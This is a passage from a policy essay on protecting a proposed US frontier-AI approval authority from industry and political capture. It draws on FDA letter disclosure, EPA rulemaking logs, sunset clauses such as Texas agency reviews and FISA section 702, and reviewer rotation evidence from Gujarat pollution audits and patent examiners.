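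Readers could now see most of the FDA's clinical and statistical objections to these drugs. According to Wicks and Butler's *Radical Transparency, Act II* (2025), the agency still blacked out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which hid most of its objections to product quality. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Complete Response Letters for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) reported that nearly all the new letters cited manufacturing or compliance faults. Outsiders therefore could not properly check one of the most common reasons for refusal. Minutes of meetings between companies and the FDA also remain private.

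An AI authority could hide a bad decision in the same way, by citing a developer's confidential security arrangements. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills argues that the FDA could narrow its definition of confidential commercial information. For AI, Congress could specify that the result of a safety test is never a trade secret, even if the method is.

Analysts told BioSpace that companies have since become more candid (*FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). When the FDA refused a drug from Disc Medicine in February 2026, the company published the agency's letter with its own announcement. One of the analysts had not yet seen anyone formally measure the effect.

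Companies have some fair objections. An unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA in April 2026 to stop publishing its drug rejection letters, or at least to let applicants contest redactions first. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports the petition's finding that at least 36 of 127 letters had revealed applications nobody had publicly acknowledged. The company also argued that competitors could learn from an applicant's expensive mistakes. Another company, Capricor, complained that it had no warning before its letter appeared and that the FDA had misinterpreted its data, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. An AI authority could give developers a few days to request redactions before it publishes its reasons, and it could post their replies beside those reasons.

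The FDA suspended publication of drug rejection letters after the April petition and resumed in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*. On October 2 the agency reaffirmed its commitment in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Six weeks later it appeared to have stopped publishing them again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

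Nothing suggests that the FDA did this to protect a favoured company, but a captured authority with the same freedom could publish only the letters that suited it. A law could prevent that by setting a deadline for publishing every letter. Experts quoted in RAPS's *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* want such a deadline, along with a log of updates and a short neutral summary of each refusal. Congress would also have to fund the work. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency did not publish the letters during his tenure because redacting them would take too many staff.

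### Who takes part when the process is open

Anyone may comment on an American agency's proposed rule, but organisations with money and technical staff do so far more often than others. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 rules that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009 to limit toxic air pollution from different industries. The EPA had listed its contacts with outsiders in each docket, including some from years before it proposed the rule. Law students sorted these contacts by type, date and the outsider's affiliation. They also read the EPA's account of the significant comments on each proposal and recorded whether the agency weakened or strengthened the rule in response.

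Before the EPA proposed a rule, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency, state regulators had nine, and public-interest groups, which were the most likely to want stricter limits, had 0.7. After the proposal, industry commented on every rule and filed 81% of all comments, while public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules and filed 4%. Of the significant changes the EPA then made, 83% weakened the rule, and rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

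Wagner and colleagues thought the rulemaking process was a more likely cause of the imbalance than weak officials, because the EPA had a reputation for resisting gifts, job offers and cosy relationships. If anything, the agency was more inclined to weaken rules after industry comments under President Clinton than under President George W. Bush.

These numbers do not show that the final rules were too weak. The students could not reliably tell large changes from small ones and sometimes disagreed about how to classify a change. The EPA also needed facts about factories that it could get only from the companies, and it started more than a third of the informal written exchanges. It might have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to relax them later. Wagner and colleagues doubted this, because courts judge each objection separately and an agency cannot predict how hard an industry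 will fight. Environmental groups won five of the six cases that reached a judgment, which suggests that some rules were too lenient, though the groups presumably challenged the rules they thought weakest.

An AI authority would probably see a similar imbalance in comments on its test criteria, with a few safety groups facing several labs that have large policy teams. A lab could submit dozens of technical comments arguing that a hacking test was unrealistic, and perhaps nobody outside the industry would have time to reply. The open comment process would then make a weak test appear to have public approval. But the EPA's dockets also let Wagner and colleagues discover the imbalance. The law had not required the EPA to record contacts before a proposal, and nobody could have counted them if the agency had kept no log.

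### Logging contacts and paying for experts

Wagner and colleagues suggest requiring agencies to log their contacts before a rule is proposed and after it is final, which they expect would cost little. They also raise the possibility of courts examining a rule more closely when one side dominated the process.

In formal hearings, federal law bars interested outsiders from privately discussing the merits of a pending case with the officials deciding it. An official who receives such a message must put it on the public record, and a party that breaks the rule may lose its case. Most approvals do not involve a formal hearing, so Congress would need to write a similar rule into an AI law. The Federal Communications Commission offers a less strict model. In many of its proceedings, outsiders may meet officials privately but generally must file a summary within two business days.

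To guard against political capture, the log also has to include contacts from inside the government. Wagner and colleagues cite a survey in which 97% of senior EPA officials said White House involvement in their rules was invisible to the public or only somewhat visible. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the ban on private contacts in formal hearings applied to the president and White House staff. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president might argue that the Constitution allows private instructions to any executive official. A duty to record those instructions would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban, and it would still show who asked for a refusal.

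If only the testing office has to log outside contacts, companies can avoid the log by contacting other officials. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 went to administration officials, so such a log might have missed it. The duty to log contacts should therefore cover any official who passes an outside request to the authority.

The government may need to pay experts to speak for the public, since a log can only show that nobody did. Suppose it paid two specialists $2,000 a day each to spend 15 working days reviewing a model's file and publish a critique. That would cost $60,000 per model, or $1.8 million a year for 30 models, which large labs could easily cover through fees. California's utility regulator similarly pays groups that contribute substantially to its decisions, using money from customers' bills. But the regulator decides which contributions are substantial, so if it were captured,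 it could refuse to pay its best critics. For AI, a separate body such as the Government Accountability Office could choose and pay the experts.

### The Government in the Sunshine Act

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 covers federal agencies led by several members, most of whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. If Congress gave the decision to such a commission, the public could attend whenever enough members to act for the agency discussed its business together, unless an exemption applied, such as those for classified information and trade secrets. The Act would not cover the officials whom the three bills in Congress would put in charge, because each would decide alone.

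The Act lets outsiders hear a commissioner's reasons and see who dissents, but it also discourages members from talking to each other. On a five-member commission where three members are enough to act, three cannot discuss a difficult case privately, so members talk in pairs, send their staff to negotiate or vote in writing. In 1984 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on agency procedure, concluded that the Act had inhibited discussion among members and led some agencies to decide in a more fragmented way. The abstract of *Rulemaking in the Shade* quotes an academic's view that the candour and flexibility needed for compromise are more likely in private.

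This can help a captor, because a lobbyist may visit all five members in turn and learn more about their doubts than they know about each other's. The chair, whose staff often carry messages between offices, also gains influence over the other members. For an AI commission, Congress could let members discuss a model privately and then require them to publish a summary of the discussion, every vote and every dissent within a few days.

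### A tiered file for dangerous evidence

Publishing the full file on a frontier model could be dangerous. A biology test may produce instructions for making a pathogen more harmful, and a report on how to bypass a model's safeguards would help others do so. Developers could also game exact thresholds if they knew them. The executive order of June 2026 avoids these risks by classifying its benchmark.

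The July FRONTIER Act would make more information public than that, but developers could remove anything from their reports that they needed to withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Almost any test result could fall under one of those headings. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Commerce Secretary would have to state the basis for each emergency order and the conditions for lifting it, and send the order to Congress.

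A law could combine these approaches in a file with three tiers:

| Tier | Contents | Industry capture it could expose | Political capture it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary, on the day of the decision | Reasons; whether each result was below, near or above the limit; number of staff dissents; contact log; conditions | A review that sped up after an executive's call, or an approval over staff objections | A refusal without a failed test, or a White House request just before it |
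| Full record, within a week, for cleared legislators and outside scientists | Every test, transcript and staff memo | A test that was too easy, or a failure missing from the summary | A minor finding that officials presented as a grave danger |
| Delayed public release | The record without lasting hazards | An easier standard for large labs over many decisions | Harsher treatment of critics over many decisions |

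In an earlier example, the law blocked models that solved more than 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but the authority blocked one that had solved only 55. The public summary would list the result as "near" the limit and the model as blocked, so anyone could see that the decision needed explaining. Cleared scientists could then read the transcripts, where they might or might not find a good reason, such as the model having solved all the most dangerous tasks. If officials had falsely described the result as above the limit, the scientists could say so without revealing the score, as long as the law let them publish their conclusion without the authority's permission.

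The second tier's main weakness is that the executive branch grants security clearances and can revoke them. In 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of several former officials and lawyers who had opposed him. Members of Congress do not need clearances, although their staff do, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. But a majority allied with the president may not want to examine the file. The law should therefore give senior members of both parties the same right to read it and to bring an adviser, and should reserve some places for scientists with no financial ties to a lab.

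Release dates should depend on the kind of evidence. A method of bypassing a safeguard could become public 90 days after the developer fixed the flaw, and test scores could become public after a year. Instructions for a biological weapon should stay secret permanently, though cleared readers could still examine them. To keep anything else secret for longer, the authority should have to persuade an outside body that a specific danger remained. Evidence released after a year would come far too late to help a developer during a suspension like Fable 5's, but it would help outsiders see whether the authority had applied the same standard to everyone.

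Delayed release also gives officials time to rewrite the file or add reasons afterwards, as happened with Anthropic's supply-chain designation. To prevent this, the authority could publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day of its decision. A hash is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing even one word would change the code. Anyone who later received the complete file could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had altered the file, and cleared readers could do the same for documents that remained secret. The code would not show whether officials had left a failed test out of the original file, so each tester should also send its results directly to the cleared readers.

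## Sunset clauses and periodic renewal

Publishing an authority's records can expose capture, but the authority keeps its powers until Congress changes the law, and the president can veto the change. A sunset clause ends an agency or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The authority's defenders then have to win a vote to keep it past that date, whereas under a permanent law its critics have to win a vote to change it.

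### How an end date changes who has to win

American legislators have put end dates on laws since the country began. In 1789 the First Congress debated whether a tax on imports should expire. According to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007), Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or one house of Congress could block a repeal.

Gerry's point applies to political capture. Suppose a president controls the approval authority and would veto any limit on it. If the authority's powers are permanent, its critics need two thirds of both houses to override the veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. If the powers are about to expire, the critics only have to block the renewal, which takes 218 representatives or, under the Senate's usual rules, 41 senators.

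A sunset clause helps an industry that wants no regulation just as much. Frontier labs that could not get a repeal through both houses and past the president might find 41 senators willing to let the power to block models lapse. The clause therefore guards better against a faction that refuses to approve safe models than against companies that want dangerous ones approved.

The effect also depends on what expires:

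| What expires | Who can keep it going | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency | The legislature | Its staff, tests and records lose their home | Texas state agencies |
| One power | The legislature | The agency survives without the power | Surveillance under section 702 |
| An emergency order | The official who issued it | The model goes back on sale | Orders under the July FRONTIER Act |
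| A rule | The agency that wrote it | The agency keeps its power but needs a new rule | A computing threshold that lapses every two years |

When an order or rule expires, a captured official can renew it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order, a 90-day final order and three renewals would keep a model off the market for 405 days. Each renewal would need a new finding, which would make an unjustified ban more awkward to continue, but no second official would have to agree.

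### The odds of surviving 25 years

Suppose a power expires every five years and Congress has a 90% chance of renewing it each time. To survive 25 years, it must be renewed five times, which has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of happening. A permanent law would have about the same chance of surviving that long if Congress had a 2% chance of repealing it each year. The power's chance would fall to 43% with three-year terms, which require eight renewals, and rise to 81% with ten-year terms, which require two.

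Repeated renewal votes favour opponents of the approval power, because they can lose four votes and still end it by winning the fifth. The labs will probably still employ lobbyists in 25 years, while the legislators and campaigners who passed the law may have moved on.

But 59% is also the chance that an abused power lasts 25 years, if Congress treats it like any other. Suppose instead that Congress has a 95% chance of renewing the powers of an honest authority and a 60% chance of renewing those of a captured one. The honest authority then has a 77% chance of lasting 25 years and the captured one an 8% chance. A sunset clause works well only if legislators can tell the two apart, which depends on records and outside reviews.

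### Why Gersen favours temporary laws for new risks

Gersen argues that temporary laws should be the normal response to newly recognised risks. Legislators know little about such a risk at first, and a recent disaster may have made the public overestimate it. An end date lets them act at once and make the long-term decision when they know more. An end date may also make lobbyists more honest, because a company that misleads Congress will have to face it again when the law comes up for renewal.

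A temporary favour is also worth less to the company. In an earlier example, a weaker safety rule was worth $200 million a year to each lab. If a lab values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the rule is worth $2 billion if it is permanent and about $819 million if it lasts five years. The lab should be willing to spend less for the temporary rule. But it will have to lobby again when the rule expires, and Gersen notes that legislators may gain more from a series of small deals than from one large one. Lower prices could also bring in smaller interest groups, so the total amount of lobbying might rise or fall.

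Legislators may not use what they learn, either. Gersen describes a hiring tax credit that Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected whom employers hired. Kysar (2011) argued more generally that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012) replied in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation* that this argument is compelling for tax law but that Kysar applied it too broadly. Their reply seems right for frontier AI, where legislators can learn much more in three years than they usually can about an old tax break.

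### Texas and its agencies

Texas has put end dates on its state agencies since 1977. A commission made up mostly of legislators reviews each agency before its date, usually every 12 years, and recommends whether to keep it. The agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, 603 reviews have led Texas to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright, and to abolish another 54 but transfer or merge their work. Outright abolition followed about 7% of reviews. The commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985.

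These figures are the commission's own and depend heavily on forecasts. It expects its 2024–25 reviews to save about $135 million over five years, after costs. A single staff estimate, for changes to prison rehabilitation programmes, exceeds that total. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007), the legislature that year continued 14 agencies, abolished one, and abolished another while transferring its functions, for savings of about $447,000 over two years.

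Letting an agency expire can remove its leaders without ending its work. The commission found that the board of the state's lottery regulator had often been passive in critical functions. In 2025 the legislature let the regulator expire and moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. Congress could similarly close a captured AI authority and have another agency run its tests.

Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 study that found end dates for agencies were associated with more consistent economic gains than end dates for rules, though the gains varied widely between states. Quandt concludes that an end date becomes symbolic unless the threat of expiry is credible. The study measured economic effects, so it is only indirect evidence about capture.

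### Surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from communications companies without a warrant for each person, including messages they exchange with Americans. Congress passed the law in 2008 with an end date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024, a proposal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The renewal also widened the range of companies that must help the agencies, so the end date forced a vote that gave the agencies more power.

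The law expired in June 2026. Members of both parties had defeated attempts at a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Legislators who had trusted the agencies with this power could withhold it once they distrusted the person in charge. A sunset clause should allow this when legislators suspect political capture.

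The collection did not stop, though. According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), a court authorises it each year, and the law lets it continue until that authorisation runs out. The current authorisation lasts until March 17, 2027.

In November the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress met. The incoming Democratic majority would probably have demanded reforms. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to put the renewal into the annual defence bill, which Congress can hardly refuse to pass. A legislature can therefore hold the vote that a sunset clause requires and still avoid a proper debate.

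### The five-year deal on drug-review fees

The fees that the FDA negotiates with drug companies every five years also depend on a law that expires. Congress created the fees in 1992. In fiscal year 2025, they and similar fees paid for more than 70% of the agency's budget for human drugs. The talks are private and end in a letter to Congress that includes performance goals, such as how quickly the agency should finish reviews.

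Since 2003 the FDA has had to hold separate meetings with the public during talks to renew the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues studied the minutes of 22 such meetings in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (2026). In the latest round they examined, 45 of the 54 people or organisations attending had ties to the drug industry. Many were patient groups, which may have their own reasons to want faster approvals, so these ties do not show that they spoke for companies. But few participants were without such ties, even though the meetings were meant for the public.

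The current fees expire in September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the terms proposed for the following five years. Companies would get more meetings about faults in their factories, and the FDA could extend a review once, by three months, while a company responded to an inspection. The time limits for reviewing new drugs would stay the same, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter*. An outside contractor would study how the agency could reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. Reducing these would help patients waiting for good drugs, but none of the three aims concerns false approval.

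In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If Carpenter's team was right, the deadlines that companies negotiate can lead to mistaken approvals even when every reviewer is honest.

### Renewal as an opportunity for capture

The fee negotiations support a serious objection to sunset clauses: companies may find it easiest to capture a regulator when its powers are up for renewal. If an AI authority's fees and powers both expired in 2030, it would bargain with about five frontier labs in 2029 while deciding whether to approve their models.

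Politicians can exploit the deadline as well. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used the approaching expiry of the state medical board to force a special session on unrelated bills. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used the state's sunset bills to enlarge government. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) suggests that the White House and Congress are unlikely to resist brinkmanship over the next renewal of drug fees.

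Defenders of sunset clauses can reply that safety advocates get the same opportunity. In 2007, congressional leaders agreed on a new fee law days before the old one expired, and they included new drug-safety policies in it (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Congress approves user fees, safety policies for FDA*, 2007). Companies wanted the fees to continue because reviews would otherwise have slowed, so legislators could use the renewal to pass safety measures that the industry might have resisted in a separate bill. Companies can also lobby to change a permanent law in any year, when fewer people are watching.

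The reply is only partly convincing. The 2007 law followed the scandal over Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In a year without such a scandal, the regulated companies may be the only group with a draft bill ready.

Congress could limit the harm by not letting the authority's funding, powers and duties all expire together. With permanent funding, the authority would never have to bargain for its staff's salaries. The power to block a model in an emergency could end after three years, because a hostile faction would want that power most. The duty to test models and report the results could last ten years, since losing it would leave the public without evidence.

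A year before either date, an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office should report on both kinds of error. It could examine approved models that later caused trouble and retest some that the authority had refused. An expiry date in the spring of an odd-numbered year would keep an outgoing Congress from making the decision.

The law should also state what happens if Congress does nothing. For example, testing could continue for another year, but the authority would need a judge's permission to block a model. Neither the labs nor a hostile president could then get everything they wanted by stalling renewal. The fallback should not be so generous that nobody notices the expiry, as almost happened with section 702.

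### End dates and reviews in AI laws

A fixed rule about AI can go out of date within a few years. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the computing needed to reach a given ability halves each year. After three years, developers could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

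The main duties in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have expired after three years. These included publishing safety frameworks, reporting incidents and undergoing outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum noted that, starting in 2028, the head of CAISI would also have advised each year on whether key definitions needed updating.

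A three-year sunset is reasonable for a computing threshold but short for a system of audits. The first audit would have been due within a year and later ones every six months. If the three years ran from enactment, then six months before the deadline Congress would have had at most four audits of each lab to study.

The draft's limits on state AI laws would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Labs that wanted to keep those limits might have accepted more audits in exchange. But Congress could also have renewed the limits and let the audits lapse, leaving the labs with neither federal nor state auditors. The draft could have prevented this by ending the limits automatically if the audits ended.

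The summary of the July FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office gives expiry dates only for emergency orders. It says the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by rule but mentions no power to lower it. A captured Under Secretary could therefore exempt more models, but the power to raise the threshold would not help an honest one cover a dangerous model below it.

End dates would work differently in the other two bills. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, Congress would have to end the ban on unlicensed models when the power to grant licences expires. If only the power expired, no developer could lawfully release a new model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so a three-year limit counted from enactment would leave only 18 months of experience with them.

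The EU's AI Act relies mainly on reviews. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the European Commission to report on the whole law by August 2, 2029 and every four years after that, but the law stays in force even if nobody acts on the report. The Commission's power to update certain technical details, including the computing threshold for the most capable models, has a five-year term, but it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects at least three months before the term ends. Automatic renewal avoids a crisis at each deadline, but it puts the burden back on critics, who would have to persuade one of those two bodies to object by about May 1, 2029.

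## Rotating, assigning and restricting reviewers

However Congress designs an approval authority, a few specialists will test each model and write down what they find. If they have grown loyal to the developer, their reports will mislead the commissioners, judges and legislators who rely on them.

### How reviewers become loyal

A reviewer who spends every day with a developer's engineers relies on them for explanations and probably comes to like some of them. Fixing problems together may make the reviewer feel partly responsible for the model's success. The developer could also be the reviewer's next employer. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that the hope of a job can influence a reviewer without any explicit agreement. The whistleblower protection and close scrutiny of meetings that deter bribery may therefore not reduce this influence.

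| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reviewers on a schedule | Friendships and shared habits at one developer | Hopes of a job elsewhere in the industry |
| Assigning reviewers at random | Anyone's power to pick a friendly or hostile reviewer | Ties that form once the work begins |
| Paying from a common fund | Dependence on the developer's money | Dependence on whoever controls the fund |
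| Repeating some reviews | Confidence that nobody will notice a softened finding | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Limiting later employment | Hopes of a job with the developer | Friendships, and jobs the limit does not cover |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that such remedies work comes from western India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a package of four changes:

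- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the work. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often too little to pay for real measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

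Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

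The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants had the strongest reason to cut pollution once reports were honest. Similarly, honest reviews of AI models would change what developers do only if the authority acted on them.

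The experiment does not show that rotation works on its own. Gujarat's old rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were common anyway. The experiment had too few plants to test each of the four changes separately, and Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor whose fee does not cover the work may invent readings even if randomly assigned, and one who wants the plant's business next year benefits from a reputation for leniency even if someone checks a few readings. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for that change, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

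American AI policy is still close to Gujarat's old system. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as a new profession that audits systems on behalf of the companies that build them. The White House accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, and Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators.

Random repeat reviews would be fairly cheap. With 30 releases a year, repeating 20% means six extra reviews. A reviewer who softened one finding would have an 80% chance of escaping a check, but one who softened findings on five models would have only a 33% chance of escaping a check on all of them. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be harder to copy because there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whereas engineers can measure smoke with standard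 equipment. Reviewers paid a bonus for matching the second team might learn to guess what that team will say.

### Patent examiners and their next employers

Assigning applications at random does not stop reviewers from hoping for a job with the firms that file them. The US Patent and Trademark Office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, and its junior examiners have wide discretion because their busy supervisors approve most decisions with little checking. Many examiners later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

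Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. These patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. An innocent explanation is possible, because an examiner who admired a firm's work might both approve its applications and want to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for signs that examiners were trying to please possible employers:

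- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their later employer.
- The leniency towards later employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring.
- Examiners who later left for private firms favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the agency showed no such pattern.

These results are hard to explain without hopes of a job, though they do not require any explicit deal.

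Other agencies show different patterns. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research finding that law firms that defended companies hired the SEC's tougher lawyers, which gave lawyers who wanted those jobs a reason to be strict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the effects vary between agencies. Frequent moves are therefore weak evidence of favouritism. A Chicago Booth article reports that over five years former SEC staff filed 789 notices of intent to represent outside clients before the agency, some within days of leaving, but that nobody had proved an exchange of favours.

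An AI reviewer's position could resemble either case. Developers want people who can find dangerous faults, which gives reviewers a reason to be rigorous. But a reviewer who blocks a profitable model may doubt that its developer will reward rigour. Reviewers would also deal with the same few developers repeatedly.

### Limits on later employment

American law bars former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, but it generally lets them join the company and advise it privately. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule, which bars them for a year from taking pay from a bank they recently supervised.

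The gap between government and industry pay limits how far Congress can restrict reviewers' later employment. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that patent examiners with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could make $160,000. The maximum ordinary federal salary is just below $200,000, and frontier labs pay leading researchers several times that. A long ban on working for any lab would deter many of the people an authority most needs. Tabakovic and Wollmann also note that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

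A ban on joining only the last developer a reviewer examined would deter fewer recruits than a broader ban, but the reviewer could still hope for a job with one of that developer's rivals. The government could instead bar departing reviewers from working for any developer for one year and keep paying their salaries during that time. If four reviewers earning $190,000 left each year, this would cost $760,000 annually. They could spend the year teaching or writing up their methods, and the secrets they had learned would be a year older before they reached a competitor.

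Paying reviewers more would help with recruitment, and Congress already lets banking regulators set their own pay scales. An extra $300,000 for each of 20 reviewers would cost $6 million a year. Higher pay seems to make officials more honest only if someone checks their work. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was fairly high.

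### What rotation gains and loses

Rotating reviewers can improve their reports even before they move, because they know a successor will see their work. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a bank in Argentina that usually moved its loan officers to new borrowers after three years. As a move approached, officers reported more bad news about their borrowers, and their reports became better predictors of default. They apparently preferred to disclose a problem themselves rather than let a successor find it.

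Accounting offers similar evidence. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner who leads the audit of an American public company has had to hand the role to another partner after five years. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it. Partners must also rotate in China, where Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors corrected companies' draft accounts more often in a partner's last year before a compulsory change and in the successor's first year.

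New reviewers also know less. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common during an audit firm's first three years with a client. This may be partly because dishonest companies change auditors more often, but a new auditor is also easier to fool.

The Federal Reserve lost knowledge of JPMorgan Chase in this way when its New York branch reorganised its bank supervisors in 2011 and many of those responsible for JPMorgan moved. The next year, a trading office in the bank lost about $6 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the team had lost much of its knowledge of that office because of the turnover. Turnover was only part of the problem, because the supervisors had also failed to carry out an examination of the office they had planned earlier.

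### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act draft, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. There, evaluators can ask engineers why a test result changed, and might notice a late modification like the one the FAA missed on the Boeing 737 MAX. The model's weights can also stay in the developer's building, where thieves have fewer chances to steal them.

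One of the sponsors, Representative Celeste Maloy, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). Bank supervision shows how quickly someone inside a company can stop thinking like an outsider. In 2009 the president of the New York Federal Reserve, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed, who described supervisors deferring to the banks and softening their findings to reach agreement with colleagues. One employee said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

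Beim relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when people may have been looking for someone to blame, and did not compare resident examiners with examiners based elsewhere. The supervisors' deference seems to have had a practical cause as well as a social one, because they needed the banks' cooperation to get information.

Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, but this does little good if managers can easily remove them. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Federal Reserve in 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. Segarra said it was because she had refused to change her finding, while the New York Fed said it was because of her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

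Resident nuclear inspectors are a more encouraging model. The NRC has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. They can enter almost any part of a plant without notice. They normally stay at a plant for no more than seven years, and the NRC restricts their financial and social ties to it. Specialists from regional offices also inspect the plants. Even so, resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse plant while acid was corroding the reactor's lid.

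An AI evaluator's work would probably be more like a bank examiner's than a nuclear inspector's. A nuclear inspector can compare a valve with a written technical requirement, while an AI evaluator would often have to judge whether a developer's explanation of a strange test result was convincing. Congress could therefore let the embedded evaluators collect evidence and have people who are never stationed at the developer decide what it means. A separate team could also run the same hacking test at every developer, which would show whether one group of evaluators had become more lenient than the others.

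### Five developers and twenty reviewers

Suppose the authority has 20 reviewers and assigns four to each of five frontier labs, which is roughly the number the Institute for Security and Technology counts. Each reviewer moves to the next lab every three years and returns to the first after 15. If the moves are staggered, each lab gets one new reviewer every nine months, and three colleagues who already know the lab can teach the newcomer.

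If a reviewer on a three-year posting needs six months to learn how a new lab works, the authority loses a sixth of its capacity, equal to more than three of its 20 reviewers. It would lose half with one-year postings and about 8% with six-year postings. The lost time would delay safe models under a licensing law. But it could let dangerous models through under the blueprint that the Institute reviewed, because a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

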